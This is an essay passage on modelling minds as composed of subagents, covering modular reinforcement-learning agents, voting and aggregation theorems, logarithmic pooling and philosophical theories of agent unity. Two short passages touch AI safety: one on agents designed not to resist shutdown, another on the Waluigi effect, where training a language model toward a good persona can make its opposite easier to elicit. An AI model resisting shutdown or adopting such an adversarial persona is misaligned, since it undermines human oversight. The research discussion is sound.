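Simulations can compare a divided agent with an undivided one more directly. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put learning agents in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. An agent could see its own square and the eight around it, and it also received four internal levels, comparable to the body's levels of sugar or water. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step, so an agent that stayed beside one resource would satisfy one need while the other three got worse. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps and had to learn during it.

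The undivided agent had one deep neural network, which learned a value for each of the four possible moves. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, its reward at each step was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need, with about as many adjustable parameters in total. All four received the same information, but each was rewarded only for the fall in its own d². At each step, the agent added the four networks' values for each move and normally made the move with the highest total. For example, suppose there are two needs, and the food network gives a step left a value of 6 and a step right a value of 2, while the water network gives them 3 and 5. The totals are 9 for left and 7 for right, so the agent goes left.

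Learning agents usually need to make some random moves, or they may settle on the first fairly good policy they find. Dulberg and colleagues started both agents with entirely random moves and reduced these to 1 per cent over periods ranging from one step to 10,000. The undivided agent did better with longer periods. The modular agent did about equally well with any period, and with a period of one step it matched or beat the best undivided agents. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because the other modules explore whenever one module exploits what it has learned. When the agent goes left for food, the water learner learns what is on the left, even though its own estimates favoured going right.

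They also fixed the fourth internal level at 20 halfway through life, a value new to both agents. In 50 runs of each agent, the modular one kept its other three levels steady, while the undivided one let them drift and did not clearly recover. But the difference between the two reward formulas could explain part of this result. With the fourth level stuck 15 units from its target, D cannot fall below 225. Suppose one other level is 1 unit off target, the remaining two are on target, and the undivided agent corrects the error. If the fourth level were on target too, the reward would be 1, but now D falls only from about 225.002 to 225, so the reward is about 0.002. The modular agent's learner for that need still receives 1. A fairer test would give the undivided agent the sum of the four separate rewards, so that the agents differed only in how many learners they had.

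The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments and finds that modular agents also coped well as the number of needs increased. It attributes this to both more efficient representation and exploration. A related reason to model human behaviour with modular learners, given in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, is that the computation a standard learner needs grows exponentially with the number of variables it must consider.

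Adding up values can also go wrong. Suppose food is one step to the left and water is one step to the right, each is worth 1, and taking either ends the game. Dulberg and colleagues used a kind of learning in which each learner estimates the value of a move as if it would choose all the later moves itself. With a discount of 0.9, the food learner and the water learner each value waiting at 0.9, because the food learner's estimate assumes the next move is left and the water learner's assumes it is right. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 and either move scores 1, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that the sum gives the best policy if each learner instead learns the value of what the whole agent actually does afterward. Voting and bargaining are other ways to combine the parts, but they also have problems.

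Real brains may not simply add up competing values either. Hunger reduces a mouse's response to long-lasting pain, but The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that hungry mice reacted as usual to brief pain from heat or pressure. Hunger may therefore weaken the signal from a lasting injury before the animal makes any choice, rather than just outweigh pain in general. The researchers are still trying to find out whether the brain filters such signals or weighs them.

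### Whether the parts deserve to be called agents

Conflict alone does not show that a mind contains several agents. Dulberg's undivided agent had a single learner, but it had the same four needs as the modular agent and faced the same choices between them. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* argues that a person is also a single agent with conflicting interests. On this view, someone who plans to save money and later spends it is one agent whose interests differ because the available rewards and punishments have changed. The paper adds that these interests cannot be agents because they cannot have utility functions of their own.

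Each of Dulberg's learners has its own reward and its own values, so "cannot" is too strong. If someone moved the food, the food learner would eventually favour different moves, and if someone switched off its reward, we could predict which of the agent's choices would change. By describing the parts, we therefore learn something we couldn't learn from the agent's total score. But Dulberg and colleagues built those parts. Nobody has intervened on Eric's protectors in this way, and one of Pope and Turner's shards might be either a partial agent or just a tendency.

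Dividing a person too completely also removes the irrationality that the theory was supposed to explain. *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* points out that if conflicting beliefs belong to two separate agents, it seems to make no sense to call the conflict inconsistent, let alone irrational. Two people who disagree about whether to check a phone are not being irrational. A man who checks his phone against his own judgement thinks that he himself is going wrong, and he can be right only if both the judgement and the action are his. Sotala can say that the man's brain as a whole was not convinced that he shouldn't check it, but then he also has to explain why the man sincerely says he was convinced.

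### The threat of a regress

Explaining a person's choices by the choices of inner agents may only postpone the problem. If Work decides to make Minsky angry, we still need to know how Work decides. If Work contains smaller agents that decide things, we can ask the same question about them.

Minsky avoided the regress by making the smallest agents mindless. In his account of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on others that start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires agents that find one, pick it up and put it in place, and the agents below these do simpler things. Dennett defended the same strategy in the 1970s, arguing that an explanation can safely use inner agents if each is less capable than the whole it helps to explain, and if a simple machine could do the work of those at the lowest level. Dulberg's modular agent meets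 these conditions, because each learner only adjusts numbers to reduce the error in its forecasts.

Minsky's agent Work is harder to defend. It seems to know that anger prevents sleep, that thoughts of a rival cause anger, and that Challenger is a suitable rival, nearly everything Minsky himself would need to know to play the trick on purpose. On a simpler account, thoughts of rivals may have occurred to him by chance on other sleepy evenings, and the progress he then made may have rewarded whatever brought them to mind, so no part of him would have needed to work out the plan.

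Dennett has since suggested that even individual neurons are a kind of agent. *dennett on the selfish neuron etc* reproduces his remarks on an experiment in which researchers sewed two fingers together. The areas of cortex that had represented the fingers separately shrank, then soon returned to nearly their earlier size when the researchers took out the stitches. He also mentions that the visual cortex of people who wear blindfolds for eight weeks starts to respond to touch. Dennett thinks we have to treat neurons as "micro-agents" to explain such changes. This doesn't restart the regress, since a neuron is far simpler than a person. But a rule that strengthens busy connections and weakens idle ones might predict the same changes without giving neurons an aim. To justify the word "agent", someone would have to show that a neuron deprived of its usual input tries different ways of getting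 more, and doesn't just respond to whatever signals still arrive.

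## Rules for combining the aims of many parts

If a mind contains parts with aims of their own, something has to turn their preferences into one choice. A procedure that does this is a *combination rule*. A *composite agent* is a whole made of subagents and described as having aims of its own. The same parts can act like a single-minded agent under one rule and cycle through the same options under another. Here, a part "prefers" one option to another only in the sense that it ranks it higher, so the arguments cover simple learners like Dulberg's as well as cleverer subagents.

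### Majority vote

Suppose someone judges possible marriage partners by intelligence, looks and wealth. Alex is very intelligent, plain and well off. Blake is intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Chris is fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. If we treat each standard as a part of the person, the parts rank the three like this:

| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Alex | Blake | Chris |
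| Looks | Blake | Chris | Alex |
| Wealth | Chris | Alex | Blake |

If the parts vote on each pair, Alex beats Blake on intelligence and wealth, Blake beats Chris on intelligence and looks, and Chris beats Alex on looks and wealth. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so none of the three is best. The final choice depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between Alex and Blake, Chris beats the winner, but if it is between Blake and Chris, Alex does. If the majority's preferences over goods formed the same kind of cycle, a trader could charge the composite agent a small fee for each swap to something the majority prefers. After three swaps, the agent would have its original goods back and less money.

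May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) reported that individuals have circular preferences, and offered a theory that predicts them when people judge by many criteria. His students chose among imaginary partners much like these three. Such cycles may be less common than he thought, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this can look like a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reconsidered the best-known evidence, which Amos Tversky published in 1969, and argued that unambiguous evidence of cycles was still lacking. In a later experiment with repeated choices between potential partners, *Transitive Mate Preferences* found that four models without cycles all explained the choices better than four models that allowed them. So if people do contain parts like these,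 the parts probably don't decide by simple majority.

Other voting rules have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out for groups of people. For the parts of one person, they are:

- The rule works whatever rankings the parts have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
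- If every part prefers one option to another, so does the whole.
- No single part always gets its way.
- The whole's ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options. Majority voting fails the second. Another common rule gives each part's first choice 2 points, its second 1 and its third 0. This rule never produces a cycle, but it fails the last condition. Suppose three parts rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the last two parts switch the order of A and C in their ranking, A wins with 8 points to B's 7. The whole now prefers A to B, although no part has changed how it ranks A against B.

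In 1986, the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker, modeled on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Kavka's *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) likewise questioned the common belief that individual choice theory has far fewer difficulties than group choice theory. If a person ranks options by several standards that share no common scale, the theorem applies to the standards just as it applies to voters. According to Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010), Krause later used the word "character" for a person's method of choosing among such rankings. Two people might therefore have the same parts and differ only in character.

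Arrow's conditions are less compelling inside a person than in a democracy. A part that always got its way would wrong nobody, and a suffocating person does well to let the need for air overrule every other aim. The parts also share a body and a history, so they may never have the combinations of rankings that make the conditions conflict. For example, if they disagree only about how much to eat, and each likes an amount less the further it is from its own ideal, a majority vote produces no cycle.

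The most important difference is that Arrow let the rule use only rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's. In a brain, competing signals may act on the same cells, so one can outweigh another. A rule that uses the strength of preferences can avoid Arrow's result.

### The weighted sum

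The obvious rule of this kind multiplies each part's utility by a weight and adds up the results, much as Dulberg's modular agent added its learners' values for each move. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain assumptions there is no alternative. He assumed that:

- each part's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions;
- the whole's preferences satisfy them too;
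- if every part is indifferent between two gambles, so is the whole.

It follows that the whole's utility function must have the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant

where u₁ to uₙ are the parts' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. If we also assume that the whole prefers whatever every part prefers, it can't have only negative or zero weights.

The third assumption means that the whole's utility can depend only on the parts' expected utilities. The first two mean that, for every part and for the whole, the utility of a coin toss between two gambles is halfway between the utilities of the gambles, and similarly for any other odds. Only a weighted sum behaves this way for all odds. The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. They also depend on the parts' scales, since doubling all of one part's utilities and halving its weight leaves the sum unchanged.

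A composite agent of this kind maximises a single utility function, and it can be very one-sided. Suppose an evening of eating is worth 1 to a food part and 0 to a rest part, while an evening of sleep is worth 0 to the food part and 1 to the rest part. If the food part has a weight of 0.6 and the rest part 0.4, the agent always eats. Tossing a coin would give each part an expected 0.5, which seems fairer, but an expected-utility maximiser can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case in 1967 to argue against Harsanyi's second assumption. The objection is stronger for people than for bodily needs. An animal can alternate between its needs without being fair to them, because food becomes less valuable to it after a meal.

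A harder problem arises when the parts have different beliefs. Suppose the animal could walk to a distant fig tree. If the figs are ripe, it will spend the day eating, which is worth +1 to the food part and −1 to the rest part. If they are unripe, it will sleep in the shade, which is worth −1 to the food part and +1 to the rest part. Staying put is worth 0 to both. The food part thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the figs are ripe, and the rest part thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Each part therefore expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the walk, so both favour it. But with equal weights the total is 0 whether or not the figs are ripe, so the animal as a whole would be indifferent, whatever single belief it held about them. Unequal weights don't solve the problem, because the same conflict arises with different stakes. If the food part had twice the weight, for example, doubling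 the rest part's gains and losses would bring the total back to 0, and both parts would still favour the walk.

It isn't clear that the whole ought to go. The parts agree to go only because their beliefs about the figs differ, and at least one of them is badly wrong. If the whole is to follow their agreement anyway, its weights have to change as it learns. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that this can be done by multiplying each part's weight by the probability that the part gave to what then happened. If the figs turn out to be ripe, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. Both parts can accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. But the whole then has no fixed aim, since how much it cares about food depends on which part has predicted better.

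### Mutual veto

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, described a composite agent that needs neither common scales nor weights in *Why Subagents?* (2019). It keeps what it has unless every part accepts a change. Suppose two parts value three options as follows:

| Option | Value to the first part | Value to the second part |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

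If the whole has C, it will trade C for A, because both parts gain. It won't trade B for C, because the second part would fall from 2 to 0.5, and it won't trade C for B, because the first part would fall from 1.5 to 1. It also won't trade A for B or B for A.

No utility function describes these choices. If refusing to trade in either direction meant that two options had equal utility, B would have the same utility as A and as C. Then A and C would be equal too, but the whole prefers A to C. The whole does not rank B against A or C, so its preferences are *incomplete*.

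Even so, a trader can't lead it through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off, as one could with the majority voters. It accepts a trade only if no part loses and at least one gains, so every trade raises the sum of the two values. That sum is 2 for C and 3 for A, and because it rises with each trade, no series of trades can return to the option it started from.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind, if it has enough members, can represent any preferences among a finite number of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this is a result about choices, so we can't use it to discover the real parts of a mind. For example, someone may refuse to trade B for C or C for B because two subagents disagree, or because the person doesn't know enough about C.

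The veto also makes choices depend on history. Two people with the same parts will each keep whichever of A or B they started with. Wentworth compares this to a market in which traders accept only deals that suit them, so what they buy as a group depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among them. He thinks human behaviour also depends heavily on its history, and bets that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several negotiating optimisers than one.

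A reader objected that many decisions in the brain seem to need only a majority. Another replied that perhaps not every part has a veto, and that the decision looks unanimous if we count only the parts strong enough to block it. This reply makes the theory more believable but less definite, because we couldn't predict anything without knowing which parts are strong enough on each occasion.

### Trading away the vetoes

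Wentworth later concluded that a committee with vetoes would not stay as it was. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that its members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Suppose the whole starts half its days with C, which it can trade only for B, and the other half with B, which it can trade only for A. It refuses every offer, so it ends half its days with C and half with B, and each part gets 1.25 on average. Now suppose the first part agrees to let the whole trade C for B, and in return the second agrees to let it trade B for A. The whole then ends half its days with B and half with A, and each part gets 1.5 on average. Both parts gain because the whole has B as often as before but now has A instead of C, and both prefer A to C.

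The bargain needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. Suppose the whole has C on one day in five and B on the other four. Without a bargain, the first part averages 1.1 and the second 1.7. If both give up their vetoes, the first rises to 1.8 but the second falls to 1.2, so the second will refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery held before any offers arrive. The first part gives up its veto for certain, and the second gives up its veto with a probability of one in four. On average, the whole then gains B as often as it loses it. The first part can expect 1.2 and the second 1.8, which is 0.1 more for each than without a bargain.

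A utility function can describe the whole after either result of the lottery. If the second part loses its veto, the whole prefers A to B and B to C. If the second part keeps its veto, the whole prefers both A and B to C and won't swap A for B or B for A, as if they had equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the parts can make a bargain like this whenever the whole prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. When no such bargain remains, the whole maximises a single utility function.

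They also list weaknesses in the argument. Their parts think ahead when they make the bargain but ignore the future when they trade. This makes more sense if something else, such as a designer or natural selection, arranges the bargain. The parts must also agree about how often each offer will come, or there may be no lottery that attracts both. Differing beliefs would, however, let them make other deals, such as bets. And once the second part has lost the lottery, it would be better off breaking the agreement, so something has to enforce it.

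Another objection is that a whole with incomplete preferences doesn't need the bargain if it can plan. Suppose it has C and knows that it can trade C for B and then B for A. It can accept B as a step towards A, which both parts prefer to C, and still have no general preference between B and the others. If it can't foresee the second offer, it never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change. This is a good reply to the claim that the parts will push the whole towards one utility function. It is a weaker reply to the argument from natural selection, which could favour animals whose parts give up their vetoes even if no animal understands why.

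Some AI researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences on purpose. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes an agent that has no preference between any short course of events and any long one. The researchers hope that such an agent will not try to stop people from switching it off. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their argument partly in response to an early proposal of this kind, and they recognise that the argument, if correct, would be a problem for such designs.

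### Multiplying probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part by the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes. They follow a theory from neuroscience, active inference, in which an agent favours the outcomes it predicts and acts to bring them about. In their model, a part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The whole's utility is a weighted sum of these, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Turning that sum back into probabilities gives a rule known as *logarithmic pooling*:

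P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

Here P₁(o) to Pₙ(o) are the probabilities that the parts give to outcome o, the weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the whole's probabilities add up to 1. With two parts of equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root and rescale. If any part gives an outcome zero probability, the whole does too, because the product is zero. Many neural networks do a similar calculation in their last step, when they add up scores and convert the totals into probabilities.

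Lee and colleagues ask when every part gains by joining the whole. They count a part as gaining if its expected utility, or log score, is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own. Suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 0.902, 0.049 and 0.049. Each part's expected log score rises from −0.540 to −0.509, so both gain. This happens because both favour the same outcome and each gives the other's second choice a very low probability, so pooling makes their shared favourite more likely.

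An ordinary average of the probabilities, or *linear pool*, would be 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and each part's score would fall to −0.805. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make one part better off without making another worse off. It has the same effect as picking a part at random and letting it decide, so each part sometimes has to accept another's choice.

A part's gain is how much less uncertain the pool is than the part, minus a measure of how far the pool's probabilities are from the part's own. In the example, uncertainty falls by 0.151 and the distance is 0.120, so the gain is 0.031. Linear pooling fails because averaging the parts' probabilities always produces a pool at least as uncertain as the parts are on average.

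Logarithmic pooling also fails to benefit every part when there are only two outcomes. If one part gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, pooling them with equal weights gives about 0.79. The first part gains 0.075, because its favourite is now more likely, but the second loses 0.250. The pooled probability always lies between those of the two parts, so if they share a favourite, the part that is surer of it must lose. If they have different favourites, both lose. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that any number of parts can all gain, whatever the weights, as long as no one part has all the weight.

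The proof shows only that there are groups in which every part gains. For some sets of parts, no choice of weights lets all of them gain. Even when a part gains by joining a group, its own subparts may lose. For example, a worker might benefit from joining a company even though the job doesn't serve the worker's desire for sleep.

Another of their theorems makes it harder to find real parts in this way. Any set of probabilities can be split into any number of different parts whose pool reproduces it exactly. So showing that a network's output equals a pool of five parts is no evidence that the network contains those five parts, since the same output could also be split into seven. To find out which parts are real, if any are, researchers would have to change one inside the network and see whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

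### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the Waluigi effect, which users have reported in language models. After a developer trains a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, it can become easier to get it to show the opposite trait. The effect is named after Waluigi, the wicked counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. Each of the two is a *persona*, a stable character that a language model can take on and that people can use to predict its behaviour.

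In the paper's model, the personas are parts of a logarithmic pool. Training gives Luigi more weight but must keep overall behaviour close to what it was, so something has to offset Luigi's added influence. Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.1, and Waluigi has an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. Raising Waluigi's weight by 0.1 as well, and taking the 0.2 from neutral parts, keeps the balance unchanged. Lee and colleagues calculate the least extra weight that opposing parts must receive, and conclude that strengthening Luigi can strengthen Waluigi.

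But this depends on where Luigi's extra weight comes from. If it comes from another part that pushes in the same direction, Waluigi needs no extra weight. The paper also states a simpler version of the result, in which Waluigi is the only opposing part and no other part loses weight. Waluigi's weight can't rise in that case, because the weights add up to 1 and some other part has to lose what Luigi gains. Developers also train a model to be helpful because they want its behaviour to change, and the more change they allow, the less there is to balance.

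A second theorem supports a possible remedy, which is to bring out Waluigi and then suppress it. For the same small amount of overall change, this reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than only strengthening Luigi does. The idea is that training can push directly against a persona once it is present. Lee and colleagues present these results as a theoretical baseline, and say that a "persona" in their model need not correspond to any circuit or recognisable character in a real one. The theorem gives developers a reason to run the experiment, but they would still have to check whether a real model that has been taught to act as Waluigi loses the ability to do so.

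### Whether probability can stand for preference

All these results assume that giving an outcome a high probability amounts to wanting it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent that gives more probability to outcomes in which it gets food. But a hungry man in front of an empty fridge wants food but doesn't expect any, and a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent may hope for sun.

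They justify the assumption partly by the way developers train language models. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next, but that text is already written, so the model can improve its score only by changing its prediction, like the predictors that Demski described. The assumption is more natural when a model generates text, because its predictions then determine what it writes. But to show that the model wants to produce a certain text, we would have to block its usual way of producing it and see whether it finds another.

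The assumption also makes the gains from pooling look better than they are. In the example with three outcomes, each part's score rose from −0.540 to −0.509. But a part trying to maximise its log score would always choose the outcome it ranked first, and score −0.223 without any help. The pool improves on parts that each choose at random according to their own probabilities, which a utility maximiser would not do. The theorems are therefore a better guide to when combining predictions makes them sharper than to when agents have a reason to join together.

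### Markets, auctions and votes

All the rules so far take the parts' preferences or probabilities as given. Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the pooling paper, thinks this overlooks the problem that members of any group of real agents can lie. Suppose eating is worth 3 to a food part and nothing to a rest part, while sleeping is worth 4 to the rest part and nothing to the food part. If both parts report honestly, adding up the values favours sleep, but if the food part reports that eating is worth 5, the whole eats.

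Ngo first set out his alternative in *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. One of his reasons is that an agent's concepts change as it learns. For example, a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get to heaven may come to think heaven doesn't exist. A fixed utility function gives little guidance about what to want next, whereas several goals acting as subagents could negotiate a replacement. Ngo calls the idea speculative and acknowledges that it is a strong assumption that parts of an AI system would understand their own situation well enough to bargain.

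In 2025 he suggested using a different rule for each kind of decision. For forecasts, the parts would trade in a prediction market, buying shares in predictions they think are underpriced. Parts that are often wrong would lose money and influence. For actions, the parts would hold an auction. The winner would pay its bid, carry out its plan and receive the reward the plan earns. A part that bids 8 for a plan that earns 5 would lose 3, so it has a reason not to exaggerate the plan's value.

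To combine values, Ngo proposed a vote in which each part names an option and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the result. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the result is partly random. The random draw also encourages compromise. Suppose two parts have equal votes, and each gets 10 from its own favourite and 0 from the other's. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 5. If a third option is worth 7 to both, they do better by agreeing to vote for it. But a part might start with an extreme demand so that the others will offer it more to back down.

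Ngo hypothesizes that agents bargaining about how to make decisions together would often arrive at something like this arrangement. We could then call the market's prices the beliefs of the whole, and the results of the votes its goals. He described the work as vague and tentative, and nobody has yet proved that bargaining would produce this arrangement.

One objection is that a weighted sum would serve the parts better. In the last example, a sum with equal weights picks the compromise at once, because 14 is more than 10. More generally, if two agents with the same beliefs combine in a way that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, both would usually prefer some other arrangement. Ngo answers that this holds only if the agents report their utilities honestly and keep to the deal afterwards. An agent that gets nothing under the chosen weights has an incentive to break it.

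Another critic doubts that agents need parts. A simple chess program can pursue a win without subagents by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with a fixed formula. The critic also points to the Portuguese man o' war, a jellyfish-like colony of small organisms, some of which sting while others digest food or reproduce. They work together so closely that we can predict what the colony will do without thinking of it as a coalition. On this view, the better an agent's parts cooperate, the less we gain by describing them as agents. Ngo replied that a system able to plan as thoroughly as a chess program might not need a coalition, but that real agents, which must act in a world they only partly understand, benefit when one part can warn that another's clever plan will probably fail.

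The dispute depends partly on whether the parts of a mind can exaggerate their values. Dulberg's learners could not, because each adjusted its values only to predict its own reward more accurately. But if learning strengthened whichever part won control of the body, parts that exaggerated could come to dominate without planning to. Someone could test this by rewarding each of Dulberg's learners for winning control instead of for satisfying its need, and checking whether their values inflate. If they did, an auction might help even among parts too simple to exaggerate deliberately.

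## What makes many parts one agent

A combination rule can produce a choice without making the parts one agent. Three strangers sharing a taxi, for example, can vote on the route without becoming a single agent. Writers have suggested four things that might unify the parts: principles that a person can endorse as a whole, plans or bargains that hold over time, the person's interpretation of their own behaviour, and the success of predictions that treat the whole as having one aim.

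We can compare these answers using an example adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman (2005). Ruth works after dinner. She enjoys a glass of wine with the meal and would very much like a second, but she works badly after two, so she resolves to stop at one. One Thursday she pours a second glass.

### Principles and endorsed desires

In *Self-constitution* (2009), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people make themselves into agents by acting on principles. An earlier essay, *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two pictures of the mind. In the "Combat Model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are separate forces that struggle for control. This picture fits the animal whose parts pushed it towards fruit and away from danger, with the stronger push winning. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion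 have different jobs. Passion proposes an action, and reason decides whether to do it. An action belongs to the person only if it comes from this whole arrangement rather than one force inside it. Similarly, a city has gone to war if its government followed the procedure in its constitution and sent soldiers to raid a neighbouring city, but not if a few soldiers carried out the raid on a whim.

As Michael Garnett explains in *Practical reason and the unity of agency* (2011), Korsgaard builds on this to argue that anyone who tries to act is thereby trying to follow the principles of practical reason, including the foundations of morality. In her view, nobody can opt out, because choosing not to act would itself be an action.

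As one step in her case, Korsgaard argues against "particularistic willing", or acting for a reason that applies only to a single occasion. She thinks that if Ruth's reason for the second glass had no bearing on any other evening, nothing would distinguish Ruth from the craving that moved her. Garnett doubts this step, and it does seem too quick. Ruth might weigh the wine against the work, decide for the wine, and have no view about next Thursday. Both considerations would have affected her decision, so the craving alone would not have determined it.

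Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, asked what makes a desire a person's own. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. Two addicts may both crave a drug and take it, but one is content to act on the craving, while the other does not want it to determine what he does. In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain, and the craving overpowers him much as an outside force would.

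Critics asked why a second-order desire should represent the whole person. Bas Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes a possible regress in which third-order desires may be needed to settle conflicts between second-order desires, and so on. Frankfurt eventually replied that a person can simply be satisfied with a desire, meaning they have no inclination to change it. That stops the regress, but a person might also lack this inclination out of exhaustion or despair. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed that, over 25 years, Frankfurt moved from asking when a desire is someone's own to describing an ideal of psychic health. Someone could fall short of that ideal and still be one agent.

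The Experimental Philosophy Blog raises another difficulty by reversing the addict's case. Sandra's friends use heroin, and she wishes she could lose her aversion to it and fit in. She rejects this aversion just as the unwilling addict rejects his craving, so Frankfurt's account should place her aversion outside her true self too. If that seems wrong, people may be judging whether a desire belongs to someone partly by whether they think it is good.

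### Plans

Bratman thinks adults are unified partly by what they do over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) identifies three features of adult human agency: people reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting agents who begin and complete long projects. A plan lets Ruth treat some questions as settled. Because she has decided to work on Thursday evening, she can promise a colleague a draft on Friday and leave Friday afternoon free, so one plan connects her actions on the two days.

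At dinner, though, the second glass may seem better than the work. Bratman argues that it can still be rational to keep to the plan, partly because by the end of the evening Ruth would be glad if she had kept to it and would regret it if she hadn't. But she has to act on this at the moment when she disagrees with it. Alida Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes the philosopher Richard Holton's observation that temptation often corrupts a person's judgement rather than just overpowering it. Ruth may sincerely decide at dinner that a relaxed evening would do her good. A resolution therefore has to discourage her from thinking the question through again, even when she seems to have a good reason to.

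*Guard against temptation* tries to explain how she could be motivated to do this. It distinguishes Ruth at dinner from Ruth as a person who lasts through the whole week, and treats each as a possible unit of agency. Ruth at dinner can identify with the longer-lasting person and act on that person's judgement. This describes what successful willpower might be like, but it doesn't explain why she identifies with the longer-lasting person on Wednesday and not on Thursday.

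Bratman also holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns a person's reasoning from ends to means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives reason to doubt both claims. The learners described earlier never settle a question this way, because each new outcome can change their estimate of what is worth pursuing. The philosopher Elijah Millgram questions whether people need unity as much as Bratman and others assume. He thinks unity has seemed necessary because philosophers usually compare it only with severe fragmentation.

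### Bargains among successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains the same struggle without supposing that Ruth's judgement is corrupted at dinner. He thinks people discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*: the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gradually over a long one. The usual formula is

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, use an example with k at 0.003 per day. Suppose Ruth can have $500 on a certain date or $1,000 a year after it.

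| When she considers the choice | Value of the $500 | Value of the $1,000 | She prefers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A year before the $500 is due | $238.66 | $313.48 | $1,000 |
| On the day the $500 is due | $500.00 | $477.33 | $500 |

Ruth's preference reverses about 32 days before the $500 is due, although neither payment has changed. Discounting at a constant rate would not cause this reversal. If every year of waiting reduced a reward to 47.7 per cent of its value, she would prefer the $500 no matter how far off the payments were.

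A personal rule can prevent the reversal by changing what she thinks she is choosing between. Suppose she will face the same choice in three successive years and believes she will choose the same way each time as she does today. Taking the smaller payment each time is now worth $500 + $238.66 + $156.74, or $895.40. Waiting for the larger one each time is worth $477.33 + $313.48 + $233.37, or $1,024.18. So she waits, even though she would still prefer $500 today to $1,000 in a year if she considered that choice alone.

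Ainslie compares this to a bargain among a person's successive selves, in which each cooperates only because she expects the later ones to follow her example. Ruth would do best to take $500 today and keep the rule afterwards, which is worth 500 + 313.48 + 233.37, or $1,046.85. The rule protects her only while she doubts that she could stop at one exception. Even if keeping it today guaranteed that she would always keep it, she would break it whenever she thought there was more than an 85 per cent chance of returning to it afterwards. A rule with a clear boundary, such as "never on a weeknight", is therefore safer than "not too often", which allows an exception on any particular evening and makes it hard for her to tell when she has broken it.

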